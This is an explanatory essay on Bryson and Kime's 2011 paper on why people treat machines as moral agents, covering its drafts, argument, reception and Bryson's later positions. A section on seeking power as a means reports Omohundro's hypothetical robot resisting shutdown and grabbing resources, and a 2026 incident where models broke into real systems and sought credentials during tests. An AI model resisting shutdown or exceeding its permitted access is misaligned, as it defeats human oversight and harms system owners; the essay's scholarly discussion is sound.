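# Bryson and Kime's "Just an Artifact": why people perceive machines as moral agents

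## How the paper came to be written, 1993 to 2011

In *Just an Artifact* (2011), Joanna Bryson and Philip Kime argue that exaggerated fears of artificial intelligence and a misplaced sense of duty towards it come from the same mistake. People take language and reason to be the essence of being human. When a machine shows some of either, they identify with it, taking it to be like themselves and beginning to care what happens to it. Bryson and Kime wrote the first version in the 1990s, when both were at the University of Edinburgh. Bryson, who has degrees in behavioral science, artificial intelligence, psychology and computer science, was at the University of Bath when the paper came out.

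An artifact is a thing people make on purpose, such as a book. A moral agent is something that a society holds responsible for what it does, such as an adult who drives through a red light. A moral patient is something whose well-being a society holds itself responsible for, such as a newborn baby, whom nobody blames for anything. Most adults are both agents and patients. A computer program is an artifact, and Bryson and Kime ask why people are tempted to see it as more than that. Their answer combines a psychological claim about perception, a claim about how dangerous AI is, and a recommendation about how to treat machines. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others.

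### Cog, the Singularity and the Tufts workshop

In 1993 a group at MIT led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks began to build a humanoid robot called Cog. On *Joanna's Cog Page* (1995), Bryson described the aim as something approaching human intelligence, at least that of a six-month-old child. The group gave Cog a humanlike shape because they believed that intelligence grows out of behaviors for moving a body, so a humanlike mind would need a body and early experiences similar to a human's.

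Bryson worked on the robot Cog in 1993 and 1994, when few people outside AI research had heard of it. Bryson (2000), in *A Proposal for the Humanoid Agent-builders League (HAL)*, recalls that a large number of strangers, many of them doctoral students at Harvard and MIT, volunteered that unplugging it would be unethical. At the time, Cog was a collection of aluminum and motors that did not work and had no plug. In Molinsky's podcast episode *The Robot Uprising*, Bryson described it as a torso with a head and four cameras, but no arms and no working software. When they learned that Cog did not work, most of the strangers said that nobody should unplug it once it did.

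That last step makes the story weaker evidence than it first seems. Someone who objects to unplugging a heap of metal has plainly mistaken it for something else, but the group hoped to build a machine with the mind of a six-month-old child, and there is a much better case for objecting to unplugging that. Bryson acknowledges the limits of such stories, remarking that "the plural of anecdote is not data", but by 2000 she had collected further examples of people who worried about switching off their computers or ignoring their AI pets.

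By Bryson's account, the project's leaders had two standard answers to the question about unplugging. At first they said that once people begin to empathize with a robot, they should treat it as deserving ethical attention, to err on the side of caution. Later they said they would stop unplugging Cog when their graduate students felt bad about doing it. Brooks had already told MIT News (1994) something very similar, but he had described the students' discomfort as a sign that the project had succeeded, not as a rule about how to treat the robot. Neither answer satisfied Bryson, because people feel for soap-opera characters and pet rocks, yet fail to feel for members of their own family who have a different religion. Education can correct such feelings, but it can also blunt them, as it did for people who grew up with slavery and saw nothing wrong in it.

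The fears came from different conversations. On October 5, 1994, Vernor Vinge, a professor at San Diego State University, lectured at MIT on the Singularity, the point at which machines more intelligent than people end the human era. Bryson and Kime's *Just Another Artifact* (1998) quotes the lecture's abstract, in which Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and asked how they might survive what followed.

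In March 1995 the philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired a workshop on Darwinism and artificial intelligence at Tufts University. The participants included the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and the sociologist Sherry Turkle. On the second day they discussed a future in which machines made all critical decisions and would inevitably conclude that humanity was not worth supporting. Brooks said this might not happen, and was called "conservative" for it. In an unfinished draft, Bryson and Kime italicized the word "might". They were struck less by the prediction than by how mild a doubt could count as dissent among scientists of that standing.

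Brooks does not fit easily with Bryson and Kime's theory that fear of machines and a sense of duty toward them have the same root. He doubted that machines would turn on people, yet his own laboratory was ready to use sympathy to decide when a robot deserved protection. One roboticist cannot refute a claim about the public, but his case shows that the two attitudes can occur separately. It also shows that Bryson and Kime were arguing with colleagues as much as with people who predicted disaster. In their acknowledgements they trace the paper's motivation to "discourse and disagreements" with Brooks and with Anne Foerst, a theologian who also worked on Cog.

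Bryson and Kime say they were also motivated by the controversy over Kevin Warwick's book *March of the Machines* (1997), which warned that machines would come to dominate people. Several members of the British AI community, including Alan Bundy, disputed this, and Inman Harvey replied in a letter to the *AISB Quarterly*, a British AI society's periodical. Bryson and Kime had a first version of their paper by 1996, so Warwick's book cannot have prompted them to start it, but it gave them a new argument to oppose as they revised.

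Bryson recalls coming away from talks in the mid-1990s convinced that well-known scientists were making a basic mistake in assuming that whatever was smartest would somehow win, since calculators already outdo people at arithmetic and have not taken over anything. By Bryson's account, Kime agreed and added that people had too little direct, personal experience of AI to judge whether it was human. The subtitle of the 1998 version, "Ethics and the Empirical Experience of AI", reflects Kime's addition.

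### From the 1998 text to the 2011 text

The paper took fifteen years to reach its final form. Part of it appeared in 1998 in the proceedings of the 15th International Congress on Cybernetics (pages 385 to 390), but Bryson thought the venue had little academic standing. In 2010 Bryson and Kime rewrote the paper for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), a leading conference in the field. It appeared in the proceedings of the July 2011 meeting in Barcelona (pages 1641 to 1646).

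Much of the wording survived, including the sentence "There is no Singularity," but the opening changed. Bryson and Kime cut the Tufts story and moved Vinge's abstract up to serve as an epigraph. Beside it they put a remark by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who in 2009 had compared technologists' visions to the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that the faithful will be carried up to heaven. A few lines later, they made a small change to their description of computer programs, from artifacts "designed and controlled by human beings" in 1998 to artifacts "designed, commissioned and operated by human beings" in 2011. They do not explain the change, but a person can operate something without fully controlling it, and people who fear AI expect to lose control of it.

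In 1998 Bryson and Kime also called their paper "primarily speculative". They promised that its final section would propose testable hypotheses and said that they were preparing to pursue the research. The nearest thing to a hypothesis in that section is a proposal for schools. Students would learn to tell a mechanism from a person by building AI "portraits" of themselves and their classmates, agents that looked and sounded like the real children. Bryson and Kime expected that children would in future find it no harder to tell an AI portrait from a friend than to tell a painted portrait from one. They specified no measure or comparison group. The 2011 text keeps the classroom idea but no longer promises testable hypotheses or calls the paper speculative, and it reports no experiment from the years between. It is also more cautious about whether experience of AI helps people understand which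 relations matter ethically. In 1998 Bryson and Kime wrote that such experience "can help", and in 2011 that it "might be one way to help".

Their claims about ethics also became more cautious. In 1998 they wrote that most research on the subject sees holding society together as the primary or even the sole purpose of ethics. That is a very strong reading of a large and divided literature, and it leaves little room for the reformer who says that a stable society is unjust. By 2011 they claimed only that keeping society together is "a significant element of ethics", whether by its nature or merely by its effects. This claim is much easier to defend but supports less, and later in the paper they seem to return to the stronger premise. When they argue that people are partly free to choose a new ethical standard for machines, they describe ethical systems as "essentially involved in maintaining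 social order".

A change in the passage on creativity matters more for Bryson's later work. In 1998 Bryson and Kime suggested that AI is a tool of creativity and not a creator. In 2011 they suggested that considering it a tool would be "considerably less disruptive" to existing ethics. A sufficiently inventive machine could falsify the earlier claim about what AI is, but no machine could falsify the later advice about how to classify it.

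Two additions have no real counterpart in the 1998 version. One compares computer memory with libraries and replaces an older passage on machines that log their own actions. In the other, which is political, Bryson and Kime write that treating AI as a new and dangerous source of ethical puzzles may "play into the hands of those profiting from the current status quo". They do not say who profits or how, so the charge is a suspicion at most, but it follows fairly naturally from their view of risk. If the real dangers of AI are those of factories, weapons and political systems, alarm about future robots draws attention away from the people who run such things now.

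### The free-will argument that the authors dropped

The largest cut was a section of the 1998 text on free will. It deals with a different fear from that of robot conquest. If AI succeeded, intelligence, which people tend to regard as the defining feature of their minds, would turn out to be the inevitable result of simple, deterministic parts working together. Free will would then look like an illusion, and personal responsibility would seem to disappear too. Engineers might also build things that were not responsible for anything they did.

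Bryson and Kime begin their reply by arguing that people are responsible for what they do if society considers them to be. They treat free will similarly, as a concept that helps people organize their behavior whether or not it describes anything real. A discovery about how the brain works would therefore not abolish responsibility or free will.

They then argue that no such discovery could have much effect on daily life. Any deterministic account of human behavior would be so complex that nobody could apply it to a particular case. Generalizing from what we see people do will always predict their behavior better than working upwards from the parts of the brain. Bryson and Kime compare the worry to that of students who learn that everything is made of atoms and wonder whether their books will fall through their desks. The theory may be true, but nothing the students see ever confirms the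 worry.

This second argument gives a good reason to think that people will go on treating each other as free agents even if determinism is true. But someone troubled by determinism usually wants to know whether people deserve the blame they receive, and the difficulty of predicting them does not settle that. Weather is hard to predict too, and nobody holds a storm responsible. The comparison with atoms also makes the argument look stronger than it is. Physics explains why the books stay on the desk, but Bryson and Kime do not explain how responsibility can survive in a deterministic world. They say only that society assigns it.

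That remark is the stronger part of the reply because it does not depend on anyone's ignorance of the brain, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. If being responsible just means being held responsible, then a society that chose to hold robots responsible would make them moral agents. Bryson and Kime could still call that choice unwise, but they could no longer say that people who saw the robots as moral agents were mistaken.

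Bryson and Kime reduced all this to one sentence in the 2011 text. They give the fear of functionalism, the view that what makes something a mind is what its parts do, not what they are made of, as an example of how identifying with machines can lower people's opinion of themselves. They cite Dennett's *Freedom Evolves* (2003), a book-length defense of the view that free will and determinism are compatible, which may be why they felt able to drop their own short treatment. Although the new title refers to moral agents, the phrase "moral agent" never occurs in the body of the paper, and the cut removed the only sustained discussion of responsibility. Most of what remains concerns what people owe to machines, which is a question about moral patients.

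### Reception

"Just an Artifact" drew a modest number of citations, far fewer than Bryson's 2018 journal article *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, which is about whether societies should make AI a moral agent or patient at all. At one point, the University of Bath's research portal, using data from SciVal, listed 39 citations for the 2011 paper and 175 for the 2018 article. A later count put the 2018 article at 195.

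The term "over-identification" had some later use. In *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, Hawley (2019) borrows it from the 2011 paper to discuss self-driving cars. People come to see a car that keeps to its lane as an excellent driver, although it may fail when it meets a cyclist or a dividing lane. Hawley thinks this probably contributed to drivers' inattention in fatal crashes. His use changes the idea, because for Bryson and Kime, identifying with a machine also involves feeling some obligation to it, whereas Hawley's drivers only overrate what the car can do and need not care about its welfare.

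Hawley, who trained as a computational astrophysicist, also admits that he dotes on and cheers for small learning programs he has written. He once rebuilt the calculations of someone else's program of this kind by hand in a spreadsheet to see exactly how it worked. His enthusiasm dipped, mostly because the job was tedious, but the program still excited him when he showed it to students two years later. This is only one man's report, but few people could have had more of the direct experience that Kime thought was missing.

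## Why people identify with machines: the argument of the 2011 paper

The 2011 paper rests on a chain of claims about how ethics works and where people get their idea of humanity. Bryson and Kime do not number them, but the argument has six steps:

1. Ethics helps to hold societies together. It evolved along with human groups, so some of its rules are accidents of history, but nearly every society forbids murder and supports the family.
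2. It works mainly through an inner sense of obligation. If only the threat of punishment kept people from crime, a good part of the population would have to join the police, and someone would have to police them too.
3. People feel obliged to whatever they identify with. The feeling is strongest toward themselves and their families, and weaker toward neighbors and others with whom they have something in common.
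4. People define humanity by what sets it apart from other animals, which were historically the things most like them. They therefore take language, mathematics and reason to be its essence, and undervalue emotion and the senses.
5. Machines now show some of these traits.
6. People therefore identify with machines, and come to feel obligations to them or to fear them.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which Bryson and Kime support by starting with infancy. A baby and its parents both want the baby to be warm and happy, so the baby cannot easily learn to tell itself apart from them by what each wants. Parents, in turn, see their children as continuations of their own bodies and lives. If people come to understand friends, state and religion by analogy with the family, they may feel that helping these others is almost self-interest. Bryson and Kime put this conditionally and claim only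 a "likely strong correlation" between identification and felt duty. Causation could also run the other way, since parents may identify with a child because they have looked after it for months.

Step 4 does not fit the incident that prompted Bryson's interest. Strangers objected to unplugging the robot Cog even though it could not speak or reason. They may have been reacting to its human shape, or to what they had heard it would become. Bryson also pointed out that people feel for pet rocks. Language and reason can therefore be only one cause among several, and psychologists have since tested others.

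Bryson later gave a simpler account of why language matters so much. In an interview recorded in 2023 for Carnegie Council's *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2024), she said that newborns pay more attention to people who speak as their mothers do, and that language has historically been a sign that a person is present. If so, people can respond to a talking machine without having any theory of what makes humans special. Bryson and Kime hoped that experience of real AI might correct mistaken ideas about human nature, but a response present at birth may persist even in people who know they are talking to a program.

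### The two dangers and the title

Bryson and Kime think over-identifying with machines is dangerous in two ways. People may believe a machine is a participant in their society, and so misjudge what it can do and what harm it might cause. They may also overvalue it when weighing their obligations to it against their obligations to people.

Bryson and Kime advise people neither to fear a system's motives nor to trust its common sense. They give examples of industries that already worked this way. Computer manufacturers used AI programs to check circuit designs, but still built and tested the circuits. Credit card companies used machine learning to spot purchases that a thief might have made, but an employee then phoned the customer to ask.

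The paper's title refers to moral agents, but the closest its argument comes to moral agency is the idea of being a participant in society. Identification can explain why someone would care about a machine, which amounts to seeing it as a moral patient, but not why anyone would hold it responsible. People identify with babies without blaming them, and they readily blame enemies with whom they feel nothing in common.

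Identification alone does not explain fear, since people do not usually fear what they regard as an extension of themselves. Bryson and Kime suggest that people know only human intelligence, and know that humans desire power, so they assume that anything intelligent desires power. In 2000 Bryson had made the more pointed suggestion that people who would threaten others if they had extraordinary talents, or who have seen talented people do so, may expect the same of robots. This is closer to projection, because it requires people to believe that a machine is like them but not to care what happens to it. Fear and a sense of duty may well both rest on that belief, but a person can have either without the other, as Brooks did.

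### Libraries, chess, worms and offspring

Bryson and Kime use computer memory to examine the idea that it would be wrong to unplug a conscious machine. Memory has obvious links with consciousness, because it gives people continuity and lets them answer for what they remember doing. Computers also store experience and recall it later. If memory matters to consciousness, it is not utterly absurd to speak of machine consciousness. If continuity of memory creates obligations, people have obligations to things that are not human. They already have such obligations to libraries, which store information for a society that feels bound to look after them.

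Bryson had already tried a version of this on her own machine. She recounted in 2000 that she had programmed a Nomad robot to remember where it had been and its past battery levels, and to announce when the level fell by half a volt. By some definitions this made the robot conscious, but she felt no duty to preserve it beyond its value as a research instrument.

The comparison with libraries is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a machine with a memory must be a person. But duties to libraries are duties to readers. A town that burns its library wrongs the people who used it and those who would have used it later. The strangers who objected seem to have thought that unplugging Cog would wrong the robot itself, and the comparison doesn't settle whether they were right.

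Bryson and Kime answer the fear that machines will seize power with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The feeling of power may spur a human player to excel, but Deep Blue's program had no representation of power or of human society, except perhaps in the numerical values of pieces and positions. Bryson and Kime stated the general rule in their 1998 text: "Aspects of cognition do not automatically come with others". Humans combine intelligence with a desire for power, love and community because of their evolutionary history, which machines do not share. Stories about robots that deserve citizenship therefore explore what it means to be human rather than what it means to be a computer.

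Bryson and Kime admit that a programmer can easily make a computer print "I want to rule the world!!!", and can also make one favor actions that bring it more power or resources. In Tierra, an artificial-life system built by Thomas Ray, programs compete for disk space and processing time. The Internet worm of 1988 disabled computers around the world by monopolizing their processors. According to the 1998 text, its creator meant it to move from one processor to the next, but a mistake made it copy itself on a single machine until that machine could do almost nothing else. Bryson and Kime say the worm no more intended this than a bomb intends to destroy a city.

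That is true, but less comforting than they seem to think, because bombs do destroy cities. The worm had no ambition, yet it took over other people's computers in a way its creator had not planned. Someone can fear that a more capable program might do something similar without believing that it wants anything in the human sense.

Bryson and Kime also use the worm to explain exaggerated hopes for AI. Its creator wanted copies of it running on as many machines as possible, much as parents have ambitions for their children. People would like to be stronger, more intelligent and longer-lived, and if they cannot be, they want their offspring to be. This makes evolutionary sense for biological children, and Bryson and Kime think that identifying with intellectual offspring may have a similar cultural use. Such identification leads scientists and novelists to imagine self-replicating spaceships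 that preserve Earth's intelligence until the end of the universe, though Bryson and Kime suggest this would not be significantly better than preserving it until the end of the solar system.

In the 2023 interview with Carnegie Council, Bryson added that some people want "immortal, perfect children" so badly that it is hard to tell whether they believe AI will provide them or are just trying to make it true. This plausibly explains why the hope appeals to people and is a reason to examine their arguments more carefully, but wishful people are sometimes right about what engineers can build.

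Bryson and Kime also discuss the fear that machines might eventually do everything better than people, which has little to do with identification. They reply that people care about doing things rather than about the results. Someone who writes a letter by hand, although email would be easier, may have understood this, and no machine can fall in love or enjoy gossip on anyone's behalf. The reply works well for love and gossip, but it does not much help a translator whose customers only want the translation.

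### How much people overrate machines

The term "over-identification" implies that people identify with machines more than the facts warrant. Bryson and Kime distinguish an ethical form of this judgment from a technical one. They leave the ethical form open because some of their readers might value the culture in a computer program as highly as some human lives. The technical form is that the public credits machines with much more intelligence than they generally have. Bryson and Kime call this "easier to demonstrate" and sufficient for their purposes, but they cite no survey or experiment to support it.

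In 2011 few readers would have questioned the assumption that someone with a high opinion of a machine's abilities was mistaken. By late 2026 that assumption was no longer safe, because AI systems had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In 2023 Bryson told Carnegie Council that generative AI performed at about the 80th percentile of human ability and could not reach the peak, because it averaged over what many people had written. AI has since passed that limit in mathematics.

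The public is not uniformly impressed by AI either. Gallup (2026) found that only 29% of Americans thought AI better than people at helping students with homework or studying, up from 26%, and this was the only task on which AI's standing had risen. People still overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks and use it more than they expect to, according to *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026). When participants had to think of another word for "enjoy", 54% turned to AI, although almost nobody had predicted doing so. But people can overestimate how useful a tool is without thinking that it has a mind.

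The rule that one mental ability does not bring the others still holds, because it never depended on machines being weak. Bryson's example in the Carnegie Council interview was loneliness. Isolation is so painful to people that solitary confinement counts as torture, and guppies, dogs and sheep also go to great lengths to stay with their group. An engineer can make a robot say that it does not like to be alone, but this does not make the robot averse to isolation. A machine could be better at mathematics than any living person and still be less like people in this respect than a guppy is.

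Bryson and Kime could therefore give up the claim about the public and still keep their concept of over-identification. On this version, a person over-identifies with a machine by inferring feelings and desires from its cleverness alone. This implies that cleverness is poor evidence of feelings or desires, but it does not rule out that a particular machine has them.

### Seeking power as a means

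A machine might seek power without desiring it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this in a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), using the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot chooses the actions most likely to achieve that goal. It will try to stop anyone from turning it off, because it cannot play chess when it is off. It will also try to acquire more energy, matter and computing time, because these would help it play, and it has no reason of its own to care whom it hurts. Bryson and Kime do not discuss this argument in the 2011 paper.

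The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), published a year after Bryson and Kime's paper, with a similar warning against expecting machines to have human drives. He borrows an illustration from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Old pulp magazine covers showed alien monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant bug would find them attractive. Bostrom says an artificial mind might have no goal except counting the grains of sand on an island. He develops this into a general claim, the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

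His other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some means are useful for almost any goal. An agent is more likely to succeed if it continues to exist, keeps its present goals, becomes more intelligent, and has better technology and more resources. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" for this because it suggests an inner urge. Most people fill out their tax returns without having a drive to do so, because not filing would get in the way of other things they want. He thus agrees with Bryson and Kime that intelligence does not bring human ambition with it, but argues that a sand-counting machine could still threaten people.

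Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) disputes the chess example, arguing that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of possibilities its designers gave it to search. More computing power would not make it look for strategies outside that space. This seems right about Deep Blue, which had no way to resist being unplugged. But Omohundro was describing a system that acts in the world and can predict the results of its actions. His argument depends on what a system can represent and do, and a program that can browse the internet and spend money is in a very different position from one that can only choose chess moves.

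Even for such systems the argument has limits. Bostrom notes that an agent may not find it worthwhile to gather resources if it lacks easy ways to obtain or use them, or if it has rivals of similar power. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to check what would follow if an agent's basic desires were picked at random, and found a bias toward choices that leave less to chance and another toward preserving the agent's own desires. This is a much weaker claim than Omohundro's prediction about almost every sufficiently powerful system. But it does not assume that the agent resembles a human being, and Bryson and Kime thought the fear depended on that assumption.

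Bryson has since granted that some of these fears, including Bostrom's, are realistic. She objects that treating AI as the bogeyman makes the problem seem thirty to sixty years away, when it is already here. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine with a harmless goal incidentally turns the planet into paper clips. Bryson thinks that human culture already behaves like that machine. It is replacing most of the world's large animals with humans, dogs, cats, sheep, goats and cows, although nobody set out to do this.

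This reply concerns what deserves attention now, so one can accept it and still think Omohundro and Bostrom are right about later machines. It is also a partial retreat from the 2011 paper's position, because if a culture can do damage on that scale with no mind directing it, machines' lack of human-like motives is little reason to think them safe. Bryson was never as dismissive as some of her colleagues, though. In 2000 she thought a disaster of this kind unlikely, but was disturbed that some of the most gifted researchers in AI said "It could never happen" and gave no reasons.

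Bryson's worries are now closer to Omohundro's. In the abstract of her May lecture, *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson (2026) describes people who have experience building such systems as horrified that ordinary users are giving unvalidated AI control of their passwords and credit cards. But she blames the people who hand over control, whereas Omohundro worried about what a machine would do with it.

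In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Omohundro and Bostrom can point out that one model looked for money, accounts and login details because these would help it finish its exercise, and discounted strong evidence that the systems were real. Bryson can point out that Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempt to conceal anything, and that the models could reach the internet only because people had set up the tests wrongly.

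## From the paper to Bryson's later position on AI, 2000 to 2026

Bryson's later work grew more from the paper's comparison of AI with other artifacts than from its theory of identification. Bryson and Kime accept that people have duties concerning AI, but argue that people already have the same duties concerning other artifacts and seldom think about them. If AI comes to run a country's defenses, power supply or political propaganda, people should take the same care over it as they should already be taking over their computers, utilities and media.

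Bryson and Kime's model of responsible use is a credit card company whose program passes suspicious purchases to an employee. Even if the program blocks a card, the customer can phone the company and discuss it with someone. They want organizations to guard against a program's errors as they guard against human ones, for instance by auditing. The model suits fraud checks because a blocked card does little harm before the customer can call, but it doesn't suit weapons, because one that fires at the wrong target does its harm before anyone can intervene.

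### Machines as vessels of culture

It is harder to say what people owe to the machines themselves. If people have obligations only to things that are biologically like them, no artifact will ever qualify. But a society could choose a cultural standard instead, because people learn much of what they regard as their identity, such as their language and music. Books, buildings and songs hold what people have thought and made. Bryson and Kime argue that if it is wrong to burn books, it would also be wrong to destroy a machine that keeps and communicates the same kinds of information.

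By this standard, a machine could count for more than a person. Bryson and Kime reply that people already rank some artifacts above lives. A country fighting a defensive war sends people to die for a language, a religion or an economy. A society could end road deaths by banning cars, but car owners evidently think convenience, or perhaps a feeling of power, is worth the risk.

These examples show that the problem is old, but not that people have handled it well. They also give no reason to value a machine for its own sake. Bryson and Kime think a defensive war is justified when people agree that the way of life it protects enriches them enough to merit the deaths, so the value still comes from people. They also say each car owner decides independently what the car is worth, but a pedestrian killed by a driver has made no such decision.

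A society might instead judge machines by what they add to culture, since listeners had already mistaken computer-generated music for a person's. If AI is only a tool of creativity, as Bryson and Kime recommend, the people who design or operate the machine are the creators, and the machine ranks with works such as the *Mona Lisa* or *On the Origin of Species*. The question remains whether anyone should let people die to preserve such a work, since the money that protects the *Mona Lisa* could buy medicine.

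Bryson and Kime propose making copies of machines, as Darwin's publisher could do with his books but Leonardo could not do with the *Mona Lisa*. An owner can normally save what a machine has learned, even from events that nobody can repeat. Since people can replace such a machine, they need not weigh it against a human life. They conclude that people can be "unabashedly biased" toward humans and other evolved beings, which are unique. Even if machines could produce theories, art or money much faster than humans, nobody would have to devote everything to building them, because ethics has always involved balancing duties to self, family, city and country.

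This argument is strong if a machine matters only for the information in it, but much weaker if the machine can suffer, because restoring a backup does not undo pain. It is also not obvious that killing people is wrong because they are unique. If doctors could copy a person's brain, few people would consider murder a minor offense.

### The right to autosave

Bryson and Kime credit the point about copying to Bryson's 2000 proposal for a Humanoid Agent-builders League, a professional body for people who make artificial people. Bryson modeled it on magicians' societies, which teach their members ethics and warn the public about the power of illusion. Members would make three promises to their customers:

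1. **Honesty.** They would never persuade customers that an artificial agent's needs matter as much as those of people or animals. Every product would carry a notice that a programmer had manufactured its apparent joy or suffering. In products for the "emotionally immature", the characters themselves would explain this.
2. **Serenity, or the "Right to Autosave".** Customers could recover any agent that learns over time after a crash or a power cut.
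3. **Selflessness.** Members would build nothing that could suffer, have ambitions in human politics or have good reason to fear its own death.

The right to autosave belongs to the customer, not the machine. Bryson expected people to become attached to artificial characters even after reading the notice, and wanted to spare them the loss. She therefore already accepted that knowing what a machine is does not always prevent attachment. The honesty rule was meant to guard against manufacturers making money by exploiting people's evolved capacity for devotion, and against people spending limited time on a machine when others need them.

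The promise not to build machines that suffer went further than the 1998 paper's warning that people misjudge machines, because it limited what engineers should build. Bryson rejected consciousness as a test of what deserves ethical concern, since nobody knows what the word means. She preferred evidence like that from studies of whether poor housing changed pigs' behavior in the long term. Animals are vulnerable to this kind of damage, but engineers don't need to build that vulnerability into machines.

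One reviewer thought the proposal was a joke. Bryson admitted that it was hard to be fully serious about it and suggested T-shirts with the slogan "Robots Won't Rule".

### "Robots Should Be Slaves" and the UK principles

In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), Bryson cited the 1998 paper's claim that both deep moral concern for robots and unreasonable fear of them come from uncertainty about what it means to be human. She added that people design, manufacture, own and operate robots, and give them their goals, directly or indirectly. By "slaves" she meant "servants you own", not people you own. She thought it good to have servants as long as nobody is dehumanized, and wrong to let people think that their robots are persons.

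Bryson's concern was that people who over-identify with robots give them time and money they could have given to each other. Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, had already distracted drivers and caused fatal accidents. She accepted that some people might benefit on balance, just as isolated old people are healthier with a dog.

Institutions could also use robots to escape responsibility. Bryson compared blaming a military robot to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees, while ignoring their chain of command. She also gave a more ordinary example, similar to the credit card one but without a person on the phone. An unstaffed railway station works well until a train fails to stop at six on a Sunday morning and nobody is there to arrange a taxi to the airport.

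Bryson also argued in the chapter that manufacturers should continuously copy a robot's memories to another site and mass-produce its body, so that nobody has to hesitate over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building. She concluded that manufacturers are obliged to make robots that their owners have no obligations to.

Bryson came to regret the title "Robots Should Be Slaves". In a blog post, she explained that she had assumed everyone agrees humans cannot be slaves, so the word would make it obvious that robots are not human. She later realized that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history, and she dropped the line from her talks. In a 2021 update, she wrote that it may now seem "insane" that she ever chose the metaphor, although electrical engineers had long used the terms "master" and "slave". She still argued that people will own whatever they manufacture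 and should not own anything that deserves moral status, so they should not manufacture such things.

In September 2010 Bryson was among a couple of dozen experts whom two British research councils had invited to discuss how robots should fit into society. The group wrote five Principles of Robotics, which one of the councils released in April 2011, three months before "Just an Artifact" appeared. The group called robots manufactured artifacts and wrote that "humans, not robots, are responsible agents". It also opposed deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users and asked builders to make it clear that a robot is a machine. This is close to the league's honesty rule, though the principles had no legal force. The principles did not forbid a robot to seem affectionate. Bryson later explained that owners should be able to find out what a robot is when they make long-term decisions about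 it, but don't need constant reminders.

### Moral status as a choice

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson described AI with moral agency as something to which people would owe obligations, which confuses moral agents with moral patients. Her 2018 article *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* separates the two, and also distinguishes taking a moral action from being a moral agent. A machine, like a trained dog, can recognize which of several actions a society prefers and choose it. Bryson still wants the owner or operator to be responsible for what the machine does, or the manufacturer if it malfunctions.

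In the article, Bryson mainly argues that scientists cannot discover whether a machine is a moral agent or patient, because societies make both their machines and their ethical systems and can change either. Some societies already protect objects such as flags and copies of holy books. She proposes that a good choice should be coherent and disturb existing norms as little as possible, which was also the test in 2011. She concludes that societies could make machines agents or patients, but would gain little and could lose human responsibility. For example, a company might blame its automation for the decision to replace its workers.

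The theory of identification has a different role in this argument. In 2011 it explained a mistake, but if societies decide what counts as a moral patient, wanting to protect a robot may be bad policy rather than a mistake. In 2018 the theory explains why people's intuitions are a poor guide to that policy. Those intuitions favor whatever seems to belong to one's own group, and companies can exploit them. Bryson's recommendation now depends on her values rather than on machines being very unlike people, so a reader who cares more about creating new kinds of minds than about social stability could accept her account of ethics and still reject her advice.

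To show how unreliable these intuitions are, Bryson observes that people treat plush toys as moral patients, citing the 2011 paper. That paper does not mention toys, though her 2000 proposal mentions stuffed animals. The citation error is small, but plush toys, like pet rocks, fit the 2011 theory badly because they neither speak nor reason.

### Prescott's and Gunkel's objections

In *Robots are not just tools* (2017), Tony Prescott argues that the UK principles wrongly generalize from what most robots are now to what robots must always be. Prescott, who studies robots at the University of Sheffield and is a director of a company that develops companion robots, argues that something can be both a tool and a companion. He distinguishes what robots are from how people see them. In his view, the principles cover only the case in which robots are just tools and people see them that way unless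 a deceptive design misleads them.

People may see a robot as more than a tool even when it is obviously a machine. In a 1944 study by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers described simple moving geometric shapes as living beings, mostly persons. Japanese owners have mourned their Aibo robot dogs. Prescott does not think such people have necessarily been fooled, since an audience can be moved by a play while knowing it is a play. If he is right, teaching people what a machine is may not change their feelings for it much. Bryson accepts that people can benefit from feeling something for a robot, as they do with fictional characters, provided they know the robot is not a moral patient.

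Prescott also considers the opposite error, treating a robot that can suffer as a mere tool. He cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that engineers could build such a robot without realizing it. Scientists disagree about whether fish feel pain, so consciousness may not require anything as large or complex as a human brain. Prescott wants ethicists to ask how anyone would know if robots suffered, though he does not claim that they could already do so in 2017.

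The philosopher David Gunkel argues from the history of ethics. He and Bryson lived in the same Chicago apartment building in 1986, and two decades later they took opposite sides in the debate about machines. With Steve Torrance, they edited the proceedings of a 2012 symposium, *The Machine Question*. In the foreword, the three editors describe how ethics began with "other men" and came to include foreigners, women, animals and the environment, and present intelligent machines as the next challenge. In his own contribution, "A Vindication of the Rights of Machines", Gunkel argues that people can no longer justify excluding machines from moral consideration.

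The history is a good reason to distrust confident claims about who does not count. But unlike women and animals, machines are designed, so engineers can decide what they will be like. Bryson complained in 2018 that Gunkel and others had neglected this choice about design. Gunkel has reviewed an argument, going back to Kant, that people who mistreat humanlike things may come to treat each other worse. Bryson gave a similar answer to this argument, that societies can avoid the problem either by treating the machines as human or by making it plain that they are not.

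Bryson also said that Gunkel and Prescott had overlooked her concern for the welfare of possible machines. She sees no reason to design a machine that competes with people for resources, longs for status or fears injury. She argues that engineers can remain agnostic about whether machines have experiences, as long as they avoid building in motivations that involve suffering. She thinks engineers have already shown this is possible, because machines play chess and Go better than people do without suffering.

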